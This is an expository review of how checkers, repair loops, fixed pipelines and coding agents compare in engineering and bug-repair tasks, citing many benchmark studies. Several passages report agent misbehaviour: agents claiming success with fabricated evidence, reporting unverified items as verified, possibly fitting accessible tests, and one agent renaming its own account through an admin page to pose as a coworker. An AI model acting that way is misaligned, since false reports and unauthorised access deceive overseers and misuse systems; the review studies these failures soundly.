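*SeqFeed* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulator feedback on 256 hardware designs. An agent received either the simulator's error messages alone or the error messages and two tools. One tool searches the simulation record for an event and returns the values of chosen signals around it. The other traces which parts of the code determine a signal and how many clock cycles earlier they do so.

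In one example, a circuit should add the numbers 5 and 10 but returns 20. The wrong output alone could have many explanations. Using the tools, the agent finds that the running total was already 10 instead of 5 before the last number arrived. It traces the error to a condition that adds a number whenever one is present, rather than when the circuit accepts it, and corrects the condition.

The researchers compared the basic version and the version with tools at equal token use, with DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek Pro and MiniMax M3, each with and without a reasoning mode. The tools raised the pass rate by 8.7 to 18.3 percentage points. With DeepSeek Flash in reasoning mode, the basic version gained 46.5 points in its first 100,000 tokens per design and only 6.9 in the next 679,000. The version with tools gained 57.8 and then 13.5, so extra tokens helped more when the feedback was better.

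Richer feedback can lower scores at first. With MiniMax M3 without reasoning, the basic version scored 13.5% after 10,000 tokens, compared with 6.1% for the version with richer feedback, but it finished at 41.7% compared with 57.0%. The agents could access the test framework that produced the final scores, so some designs may fit the tests without being fully correct.

### Putting cheap checks before expensive ones

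Engineers often run several checkers in order, so that a simulator does not waste time on a file that cannot be opened. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) did this for computer-aided design (CAD). Models wrote code for mechanical parts that had to carry a given load within a given space. The system first ran the code, then divided the part into small elements (a mesh), and then calculated the stress in each one.

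Each stage caught failures that the earlier ones had missed. Depending on the model, 96% to 98% of scripts ran, 76% to 88% of parts could be meshed, and 81% to 87% completed the simulation. The meshing and simulation rates probably have different denominators, because the simulation rate is higher for two of the four models.

A part that completes the simulation may still be too weak or needlessly heavy. The target was a safety factor (the material's strength divided by the highest stress) between 2 and 5. With feedback from the simulation, 49 of 83 designs (59%) met the target. When the reviewing agents could judge only pictures of the part, 6 of 27 (22%) met it, and at least half of each model's designs were too strong.

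The results also show that the loop improved designs only until they passed the check. The task was to make parts as light as possible, but the checker accepted any safety factor from 2 to 5. First drafts were usually too strong, and the loop reduced their safety factors until they entered that range. The averages ended between 4.0 and 5.0, so many parts were probably heavier than necessary. A checker that also scored weight would have given the loop feedback for making them lighter.

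Tu and colleagues added checks one at a time to SemaPLC, an agent system for PLC programs, and measured the effect. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked on 65 tasks within existing projects. The behaviour score is the average agreement between a program's outputs and those of a hidden reference program.

| Checks available to the agent | Compiles | Behaviour score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
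| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Review against the specification | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| The above and a compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| The above and test runs | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 |

Test runs added 10.4 points to the behaviour score but only 1.5 to the compile rate, so they mainly corrected programs that already compiled. The compiler produced a larger gain with fewer tokens, 13.4 points for 14,000 tokens compared with 10.4 points for 55,000. Each added check also allowed more revisions, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

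### When may an agent declare a task complete?

An agent can run a check, edit the file afterwards and still report that the check passed. SemaPLC prevents this by letting code decide when a task is complete. The agent chooses its edits, but code accepts the result only under these rules:

- every required check has a result that meets its criterion, and the log of tool calls confirms it
- any edit to the program cancels all earlier results, however small the edit
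- each check allows at most two repairs, and later edits do not reset the count
- the delivered file is identical to the one that last compiled
- if the repairs or the overall budget run out first, the system reports the task as incomplete and lists the results

These rules guarantee that the results belong to the delivered program, but they cannot improve the checks. Chen, Hu and colleagues ran SemaPLC with GPT-4o on their 301 tasks. It accepted 75 programs, of which 69 were correct. But 138 of its final programs were correct, so it failed to accept half of the correct ones. Of those 69, it had rejected 42 and had no complete, up-to-date result for the other 27.

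A rule this strict suits work where a wrong program is dangerous and an engineer can review the incomplete tasks. It is wasteful if those tasks go back into the loop. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much the completion rule itself contributes at an equal budget.

### What to measure before building a loop

An engineer can estimate a checker's value by running it on a few dozen outputs whose correctness is already known. The share of correct outputs it rejects gives its false-alarm rate. These correct outputs should include several different solutions to the same task, because a checker may accept only the one its author had in mind. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of its own checkers that found 28 defects, of which 24 made a checker reject correct work and two made it accept wrong work. The researchers had at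 first blamed the model in all but one case.

Running the checker on outputs known to be wrong gives an estimate of its missed-fault rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Planted faults are easy to produce, but the model's own past mistakes are better evidence because they are more like the ones the checker will have to catch in use. Small samples can mislead. If a checker catches all of 30 wrong outputs, its true missed-fault rate could still be as high as about 10%.

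Running the checker twice on the same outputs shows whether its verdicts are repeatable. Yin and colleagues include this step in an audit of existing benchmarks. The audit led them to discard 45 of 267 tasks because the original materials were faulty. In 35 of the 45, the software counted skipped tests as passes.

It also helps to count how many failures come with a message that identifies the fault, and how many checks end without a verdict. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) points out that some wrong programs run without an error, so the repair step has nothing to use. If such cases are common, blind resampling may be a better use of the budget than revision.

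The checker's error rates and the model's first-attempt success rate give a rough estimate of the highest success rate that repeated attempts can reach. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the checker has the error rates that Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured for typical inputs. The success rate could then never exceed 78%, however many fresh attempts the model made. With their one extra test input, the limit would be 96%. Improving the checker would help more than adding attempts, at least until the model changes and the rates have to be measured again.

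## Why might an agent recover from errors that defeat a pipeline?

An agent can return to the step that caused a failure, look up information it lacks, change its plan, or adapt to an input its programmers didn't anticipate. A fixed pipeline can do these things only where someone has written code for them. In the closest test of this difference, letting a model choose which stage to revisit raised the share of workable engineering solutions by 8 to 17 percentage points. But agents leave many of their errors uncorrected, and a pipeline with good checks between its steps can get much of the same benefit.

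### How errors build up over several steps

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

If the system detects 80% of its errors and fixes 70% of those, it repairs 56% of all errors. This raises the reliability of each step from 95% to 97.8% and the chance of completing the task to 80%.

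False alarms can cancel this gain, just as they can in a single round of revision. If the system also flags 10% of its correct steps as wrong, and breaks 30% of those while trying to fix them, it makes 3% of its correct steps wrong. Each step then has about a 95% chance of ending up correct, and the chance of completing the task falls back to 60%.

In general, the reliability of a step after checking and repair is

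q = a(1 − hg) + (1 − a)dr

where a is the chance that the step is right at first, d is the share of errors the system notices, r is the share of noticed errors it fixes, h is the share of correct steps it flags, and g is the share of flagged correct steps it breaks. A task of n steps succeeds with probability q^n. The table uses the same rates as above for ten steps.

| Accuracy of each step | No repair | Repair | Repair with false alarms |
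|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 64% | 48% |
| 95% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% | 71% |

When correct steps are sometimes flagged as errors, the same repair process helps a model that gets 90% of its steps right, makes almost no difference at 95%, and does serious harm at 99%, where there are few real errors to fix.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened in the others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from a similar assumption, and also assumes no self-correction, but finds that the accuracy of real models changes over a long task. The formula's estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose steps never fail in half of the tasks and succeed 90% of the time in the other half. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but 67% of ten-step tasks succeed instead of the 60% the formula predicts. The estimate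 can be too high when one early mistake causes several later ones.

The repair rate also varies between models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a comparison of three models in which the weakest, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help, while the strongest, with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7%. The errors that stronger models still make may be harder to fix. The survey also notes that how often a model detects errors does not predict how often it corrects them, so d and r need to be measured separately.

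The formula is the same whether code or the model chooses the next step. If code runs a checker after each of the ten steps and asks for a correction when it fails, the pipeline's success rate also rises from 60% to 80%. An agent that has the same repair rate but takes 20 steps to do the same work would succeed only 64% of the time.

### Checks between the steps of a pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, show how much a fixed pipeline can gain from checks in the right places. In their four-stage pipeline, one model call extracts figures from a company's financial filings, the next calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews it. Each later stage receives only the text from the stage before. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures in the first stage's output and tracked them through the later stages.

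In one example, the first stage gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second stage calculates a percentage increase from the wrong figure, and the third attributes the increase to supply chain problems. The reviewer has no source documents, finds the report consistent, and approves it. When GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the sources, it detected 72.0% of the planted errors after the first stage but only 50.9% after the last.

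The researchers then added a program that compared the numbers in the text with reference figures. Without any checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived in the final report. A check at the end left 58.4%, while checks after every handoff left 16.2%. The comparison exaggerates the importance of timing, because the end check could only detect errors, whereas the earlier checks also passed corrections to the next stage. The program also had the correct figures, which many real pipelines would lack.

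The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. The second and third checks caught 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so the three would have caught 89% if their successes had been independent. But the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found. Adding more checks of the same kind therefore helps less than the formula for independent checks predicts.

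Later model calls can also repair earlier mistakes without a separate checker. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with a chain of three models: one proposes an answer, the second reworks it and the third reviews it. As the second model, Claude Sonnet 4 had a repair rate of 10.0% and a harm rate of 0.25%. As the third, its rates were 3.0% and 1.9%, perhaps partly because fewer errors remained by then. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three roles, the chain scored at most 1.1 points higher than a single call to the model, which already answered 84% to 99% of the questions correctly.

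### Going back to the stage that caused the error

Some errors, such as overlooking the librarian in the library loan example, become visible only several steps after they occur. Retrying the last step would not help because its input is already wrong, so the work has to return to an earlier step.

*EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to choose where to return after an error, using 53 open-ended engineering problems in areas such as scheduling, system design and control. A solution counted as feasible if it kept to the data in the problem and met every constraint. Programs checked feasibility, and human experts confirmed the verdicts.

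Both versions of the system divide the work among five roles, which analyse the problem, model it mathematically, verify the model, solve it and evaluate the result. In the fixed version, the roles run in this order, and a poor evaluation sends the work back to the beginning. In the free version, another LLM reads the errors so far and chooses which role should act next.

| Model | Feasible, fixed order | Feasible, free routing | Cost per problem, fixed | Cost per problem, free |
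|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 of 53 (47%) | 34 of 53 (64%) | $0.47 | $0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 of 53 (40%) | 27 of 53 (51%) | $0.90 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36 of 53 (68%) | 40 of 53 (75%) | $0.09 | $0.07 |

Free routing solved more problems with all three models. It cost slightly more with GPT-4o but less with the other two, probably because it could redo one stage instead of all five. However, even the largest difference, nine problems with GPT-4o, would not be statistically significant if the two sets of results came from separate samples (p ≈ 0.08). A problem-by-problem test might give a clearer answer.

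The fixed version was also a rather weak baseline, because it always restarted from the first stage, even when the error was in the code for the solver. Zhou and colleagues did not test a pipeline with better rules that a programmer could have written, such as sending solver errors to the modelling stage and missing data to the analysis stage. Their result is good evidence that going back to the right stage helps, but weaker evidence that a model has to choose the stage. Laule and colleagues' comparison of planning systems has the same limitation.

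The coordinator was not entirely free, because its prompt contained guidelines on how engineers usually proceed and the harness forced a change of role when the same failure kept recurring. Turning off the forced changes led to more unnecessary retries but did not noticeably reduce the quality of the solutions.

Most of the improvement over a single call came from the stages and checks that both versions shared. With a single call, GPT-4o found feasible solutions to three of the 53 problems. The fixed version added 22, and free routing added another nine.

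### Finding missing information and changing the plan

An agent can search for information when it discovers a need for it. It has many opportunities to do so in computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of liquids and gases. OpenFOAM, a widely used CFD program, reads its settings from text files that must agree with one another. Before the simulation can run, another program divides the space into a mesh of small cells.

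In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this work to OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent that can search and edit files and run commands. With the model MiniMax-M2.1 and OpenCode's default instructions, the agent ran four of nine simulations to the end. The researchers then told it to find the most similar OpenFOAM tutorial on the computer, copy it, change as little as possible, and use the error logs to fix the first fault. With these instructions, it ran all nine to the end using fewer tokens and tool calls, and seven of the results closely matched the reference solutions.

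Error logs made some repairs easy. In one run with the default instructions, the agent chose a type of gas mixture that the installed version of OpenFOAM did not support. The log showed both the unsupported type and the supported one, so a small edit fixed the crash. But fixing such errors was often not enough, because the agent still chose settings that later made the simulation unstable.

This is better evidence that good instructions help than that the agent's freedom helps. OpenCode could search the tutorials in both conditions, but it worked well only when the researchers told it to start there. A programmer could turn those instructions into a fixed pipeline, at least for cases close to a tutorial. The researchers did not test such a pipeline, and they ran each case only once. Jouini's cloud-configuration experiment is stronger evidence that letting an agent choose what to look up can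 help.

Some mistakes did not produce a useful error. Four other cases required simulating flow around an obstacle. MiniMax-M2.1 left the obstacle out of the mesh in two of them, and in a third it copied a tutorial's mesh without moving the cylinder to the required position. OpenFOAM can simulate an empty channel without any error, so an agent that relies on the logs gets no warning. The agent completed all four cases when it used GPT-5.2 instead.

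There is less evidence that changing the plan during a task helps. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared an agent that planned a whole website task in advance with one that chose each step as it went. The step-by-step agent got back on track after about 36% of its departures from the route a human had taken, compared with 31% for the agent that planned in advance. It completed 38.4% of the tasks, compared with 36.3%. These differences are small, and a departure from the human's route is not always a mistake.

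### Inputs that nobody planned for

Engineering scripts often break when another team or company changes its file format. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested whether an agent could cope with such changes at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine parts. The agent had to process the forces on a structure at the rear of an engine so that engineers could check its strength.

The new data differed from the old in four ways. The file was in YAML, another text format, instead of JSON. It used imperial units instead of metric, and it labelled certain points "left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard". The engine manufacturer had also asked for all forces in one direction to be multiplied by 1.04.

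A script written for the old data would stop at the unfamiliar file format. If a programmer fixed only that, the script would treat the imperial values as metric and calculate the wrong forces without reporting an error. The changed labels would cause a failure later, when the structural simulation looked for points that did not exist.

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, read the company's written procedure and the new files. It identified all four differences and proposed a plan, then wrote a conversion script and used the company's software for the calculation. Its results were correct in all ten test runs. Two engineers also used the agent. One delegated the whole task and the other asked for one step at a time, and both got the same output.

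Ten successes in a row are encouraging, but a system that succeeds only 74% of the time would also produce them in about one of every 20 ten-run series. By the paper's calculation, it takes 29 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. All ten runs also used the same data, so they give little evidence of how the agent would handle other changes.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues did not run a conventional script for comparison, although it is fairly clear how one would have failed. The four changes were not all complete surprises, since the task description stated the 1.04 factor. During development, the researchers also had to add experienced engineers' unwritten knowledge to the company's written procedure, because an agent cannot follow rules that were never recorded.

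Once engineers know about a change, they can update a script to handle it, so the agent's advantage is greatest the first time a new kind of input arrives. *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in simulations of 140 designs for a fuel injector. A coding agent helped build the procedure, and an engineer reviewed it on the first three designs. Scripts then ran the other 137. When some cases stored their output in a different place, the agent and engineers corrected the scripts and kept the correction for later cases.

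Adapting to a strange input is not always desirable. If a file is in the wrong format because someone sent the wrong file, a pipeline that stops may be safer than an agent that finds a way to use it.

### How often do agents recover?

Agents corrected between about a third and two thirds of their errors in the largest study to measure this directly. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using desktop applications and websites. Two models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label.

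| Tasks | Model | Errors corrected without outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6% |
| Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% |
| Desktop | Kimi K2.5 | 60.9% |
| Web | GPT-5 | 32.8% |

The average for the desktop tasks was 54.8%, close to the 56% in the ten-step example. The lower rate on websites may be due to the different harness and the lack of screenshots in the web records, rather than to the model. Without screenshots, it was harder to confirm that an agent had corrected an error.

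When agents recovered, they took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, though the longest recovery took 78 steps.

Agents did no better when they corrected only some of their errors than when they corrected none. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 18.0% of those in which they corrected only some, and 20.6% of those in which they corrected none. This fits the assumption that one remaining error can ruin a result, though not every error does, since agents completed some tasks without correcting any. The comparison doesn't prove that recovery caused the higher completion rate, because agents may recover more often on easier tasks.

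Recovering from one error also made some later recoveries more likely, or was at least correlated with them. After correcting an error, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. The repair rate in the formula is therefore not independent from step to step.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 command-line runs by coding agents, covering seven models from 2025 and three harnesses. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. A pipeline with no way to correct errors would probably have failed many of these tasks.

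Successful and failed runs received visible signs of an error about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs, and in only 37% of failed ones before it was too late to recover. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful attempts.

None of these studies ran a fixed pipeline on the same tasks. They show that agents often recover from errors, but not how many of those errors a check-and-retry loop would have caught.

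### Why agents leave errors uncorrected

False assumptions were the most common cause of failure in Zhao and colleagues' study, at 31% of the failed runs. In one run, an agent tried to enter a software project's folder to build a website there. The command failed without a message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message came 21 steps after the mistake, when the agent tried to save its work to the project's history.

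Mistakes like this tend to happen early and stay hidden at first. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error occurred at a median of step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps. The agent typically had only one more step before the point from which it never recovered, but visible signs of the error didn't appear until around step 16. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports similarly early first mistakes, with medians of 14, 7 and 2.5 steps on three sets of tasks. Zhao and colleagues identified the decisive errors in hindsight, so a faster or better response might have saved some of the runs.

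Once recovery had become unlikely, most agents carried on working. The table shows what they mainly did.

| Behaviour after the point of no recovery | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% |
| Tried to fix the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
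| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |

Trying to fix the wrong problem wasted the most effort because each repair could look reasonable. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same tendency of agents to patch the latest output instead of checking the assumption behind it. The freedom to return to an earlier step helps little if the model does not identify that step as a possible source of the error.

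Agents also repeat actions that have already failed. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, weak models avoided repeating an identical call only 35.7% of the time. Keeping the failed call in the context may be part of the cause. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment with very small models in which doing so raised the probability of repeating the call from 0.06 to 0.54. A description of the failure, generated by the software that ran the tool, removed 76% of this effect. The result resembles the anchoring that Verma described, but it may not apply to larger models.

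In other cases, the agent has the evidence it needs but does not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs the agents did not act on it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Narasimhan's code-analysis agent had a similar weakness.

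An agent, tool or checker flagged a fault in 31% of the runs, but no response completely removed the false information. The agents typically replanned their next action but kept the belief behind the mistake, so the same problem soon returned.

These figures probably make agents look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and when an agent fully corrected its mistake, the run would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample. A model rather than a person labelled the runs. Some failures were also not really the agents' fault. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in one of the original collections, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the harness then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

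Greater freedom also lets agents make mistakes that a narrow pipeline could not. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to use a company chat system to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some files were. It opened the administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different person and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A pipeline that could only message a given address could not have renamed an account, though it too might have failed to get an answer.

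Code can limit some of these failures without taking every decision away from the agent. It can block a call that has already failed with the same inputs, or run a final check before accepting a claim of success. False assumptions are harder to catch. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 watch the runs for signs of failure, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before recovery became impossible. Giving it the task's requirements raised the share of already failed runs it detected from 18.2% to 28.8%.

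## Do stronger models change the answer? The record in software repair

For repairing bugs in large programs, the advantage has shifted from fixed pipelines to agents since 2024. That year, a fixed pipeline called Agentless solved more problems on a standard benchmark than any agent with published source code. In a 2026 comparison on the same benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 168 problems as an agent and 87 inside Agentless. Training models to work as agents explains much of the shift. Nobody appears to have published a test of a current frontier model in both designs.

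### How Agentless repairs a bug

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of problems that users reported in real Python projects on GitHub. A system receives the report and the project's code and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes tests that the system cannot see. Two smaller versions are in common use: SWE-bench Lite, with 300 problems, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 that people screened for unclear reports and unfair tests.

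Much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place. A project can have hundreds of files with thousands of lines each, and the fix may change only a few of those lines. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, divided the work into locating the fault, writing candidate patches, and testing them to select one. Code runs the same steps for every problem:

1. The model reads the bug report and a tree of the project's file and folder names, and lists the files most likely to need a change. A separate search finds files whose text resembles the report. The pipeline keeps three files.
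2. The model sees only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and picks the ones worth examining.
3. The model reads the full code of those parts and chooses where to edit. The pipeline draws four sets of edit locations.
4. For each set, the model writes ten patches, which makes 40. Each one gives a passage to find and the text to put in its place.
5. The model writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. Code runs them on the unrepaired project, discards those that fail to show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.
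6. Code runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. Of these, it keeps the ones that pass the new test, if there are any, and submits the patch that occurs most often.

One of the bugs was in sqlfluff, a style checker for database queries. The test for this bug gives sqlfluff a query containing two discouraged functions and checks that each warning names the right one. It prints "Issue resolved" if both warnings do and "Issue reproduced" if they don't.

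Agentless makes 40 fresh attempts at a patch and uses tests to choose among them. It never feeds a failed patch or its error message back to the model, so it is not a check-and-retry loop.

### Scores and costs in 2024

Xia and colleagues ran Agentless with GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. They took the other systems' results from the public leaderboard or from the systems' own papers.

| System | Model | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem |
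|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 96 (32.0%) | $0.70 | 78,000 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 92 (30.7%) | not published | not published |
| Moatless | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 (26.7%) | $0.17 | not published |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 (23.0%) | $1.62 | 521,000 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 55 (18.3%) | $2.53 | 498,000 |
| Text search and one call | GPT-4 | 8 (2.7%) | $0.13 | not published |

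With the same model, SWE-agent used more than six times as many tokens as Agentless and solved 41 fewer problems. Some closed commercial systems solved more problems than Agentless, up to 43.0%, but their makers published neither code nor costs. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and its o1 models.

Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' poor results on the models of the time. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, and the models misused tools, explored unhelpful parts of the code and built on their own mistakes. But part of the Agentless pipeline's lead may also have come from selection, because it chose among 40 patches, while a run of SWE-agent produces one.

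Agentless also had weaknesses. In 30% of cases, its final patch missed at least one file that the developers had changed, although a bug can sometimes be fixed elsewhere. Its tests were worse: the model wrote a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 of the 300 problems, but only 94 of these tests passed with the developers' own fix. The pipeline still worked adequately because it also used the project's existing tests and a vote among the patches.

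### Agents take the lead

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 33% of the problems in August 2024, and leading agents solved more than 70% by mid-2025, according to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025). Between those dates, pipelines and agents scored about the same. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8% in a pipeline like Agentless, with 40 patches and 40 tests, and 49.0% in a single attempt in SWE-agent. Agents using newer models then scored higher than pipelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 62.3% in SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 72.7%, while the best pipeline result in the same paper was 60.4%.

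Those scores come from different organisations with different settings. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, running the same models in five repair systems on all 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87 in the Agentless pipeline and 168 in mini-SWE-agent, a very small agent that works only by typing commands. Qwen3.5 27B, a model with downloadable weights, solved about 94 in Agentless, which was fewer than the 118 it solved in mini-SWE-agent but more than the 69 it solved in the more elaborate SWE-agent.

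The 81-problem gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 may overstate the agent's advantage. The researchers ran Agentless without its search for similar text, because that search needs a kind of model they did not have, and they ran both models without a reasoning mode. But the missing search is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in 2024 GPT-4o picked out the right files for 79% of the problems from the file names alone.

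More surprisingly, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87 problems in Agentless, while the much older GPT-4o solved 96. The pipeline's early steps may be the reason. If the first step picks the wrong files, none of the 40 patches can be right, however well the model writes code, but an agent can open another file if it finds nothing wrong in the first.

The same study shows that better information can matter as much as the choice of design. Smytzek and colleagues ran each project's passing and failing tests, recorded what the program did, and gave the repair systems a short diagnosis listing the conditions and values that set the failing runs apart. Averaged over the five systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 48.5% of the problems without the diagnosis and 70.9% with it, while Qwen3.5 solved 31.2% without it and 56.1% with it. All five systems improved significantly, including Agentless. A diagnosis of a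 different bug from the same project made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from a longer prompt. However, the diagnoses depended on the developers' tests, which often don't exist when a user first reports a bug.

Pipelines are still improving and sometimes still beat agents. In *VulnResolver* (2026), a study of repairing security flaws, a simple workflow modelled on Agentless fixed 48.8% of the flaws, while SWE-agent fixed 37.5% with the same model. *IssueExec* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improves the step that finds the fault. It looks for existing tests that resemble the bug report, runs them, and uses the list of functions they executed to narrow the search. With this step added, Agentless solved 17.7% more problems. That fits the view that locating the fault is what limits the pipeline.

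### What training for agent work adds

A model can score badly as an agent because it is a poor programmer, or because it has little practice with tools and long tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that helps to separate these two causes. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solves 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-agent-LM-32B, the same model after further training on recorded SWE-agent runs, solves 40.2%.

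The extra training mainly taught the model to do one kind of task in one kind of harness, rather than making it a better programmer in general. The researchers tested both versions, without any agent harness, on three tasks from Django, the web framework that supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified. The trained version did slightly better at writing methods (functions that belong to a class) and worse at completing and repairing them. It also did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little, but none is close to a gain of 33 points.

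#### Pipeline training as preparation

Training a model for pipeline work also seems to help. Yang and colleagues at Moonshot AI built Kimi-Dev from Qwen 2.5 72B and first trained it for pipeline work. They used about 150 billion tokens, mostly taken from GitHub or written to resemble such work, then taught the model to reason at length with examples from DeepSeek R1. In the last stage of this training, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing patches and tests only when running them gave the right result.

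At test time, the model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each problem, and code ran every test on every patch. A patch scored well if it made failing tests pass without breaking tests that had passed before. This gave the 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the best score for a pipeline at the time. With only one patch and one test, the score was 48.0%, so selection accounts for about 12 points. Three patches with three tests did better than a simple vote among 40 patches.

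Yang and colleagues then trained the model on 5,016 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in SWE-agent. As an agent, it solved 48.6% of the problems in one attempt, nearly the same as the pipeline's score with one patch. For this model, then, the pipeline's 60.4% came from making more attempts rather than from the fixed order of steps. At least one of the agent's ten attempts was right for 74.0% of the problems, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%.

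The pipeline training made the agent training far more efficient. The original Qwen model needed about 400 million tokens of agent runs to reach its best score, and Kimi-Dev matched that score after about 8 million. But more than half of the 150 billion tokens in the pipeline training came from synthetic data that included examples of agents at work, so part of the gain may come from those examples.

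The agent's runs provide better evidence for shared skills. Yang and colleagues marked the point in each run when the agent had finished its first fix but had not yet tested it. Across three runs of the 500 problems, submitting at that point would have solved 605 in total, and continuing to the end solved 718. So about five in six of the agent's successes depended on finding the fault and writing the right patch, which a pipeline also does. The original Qwen model, after the same agent training, solved 484 at that point and 578 by the end.

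### A task that was easier without an agent

Shibaev and colleagues also found a task on which an agent harness made results worse. The model had to write a missing method in Django from a description of what the method should do. Without a harness, the model received the description and the rest of the file in a single call. With the SWE-agent harness, it received the description and the file's location, and had ten steps to open the file, write the method and submit it. The table gives the share of 359 methods that passed Django's tests.

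| Model | One call | Agent, ten steps | Agent, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 64.1% | 8.6% | not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 52.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% | not tested |

Although SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained in this harness, as an agent it needed up to 75 steps to come close to its single-call score. Running out of steps seems to have caused most of the difference. The single call also started with a file that the agent had to fetch.

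That is much of the difference between this task and repairing a bug. The programmer knew which file mattered and could put it in the prompt, so the agent had little to discover. Many engineering tasks are like this. The librarian's loan process and the description of a production line each fit in one prompt, while the cause of a fault in a large program usually has to be found.

Training a small model for one harness can make it worse outside that harness. SWE-agent-LM-7B gained 24.5 points in the agent harness but lost 47 in the single call. The loss was mostly because it wrapped its answers in an agent's formatting, which the test program could not read. The 32B model remained capable in both settings.

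### Smaller agents and smaller differences

The harness has become less important for strong models. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven agent harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines: a loop, a prompt template, one tool for running commands, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its developers report SWE-bench Verified scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the systems used different models and were tested at different times. In all eleven harnesses, models find files with ordinary text search and file listings, not with the search by similarity of meaning that Agentless uses.

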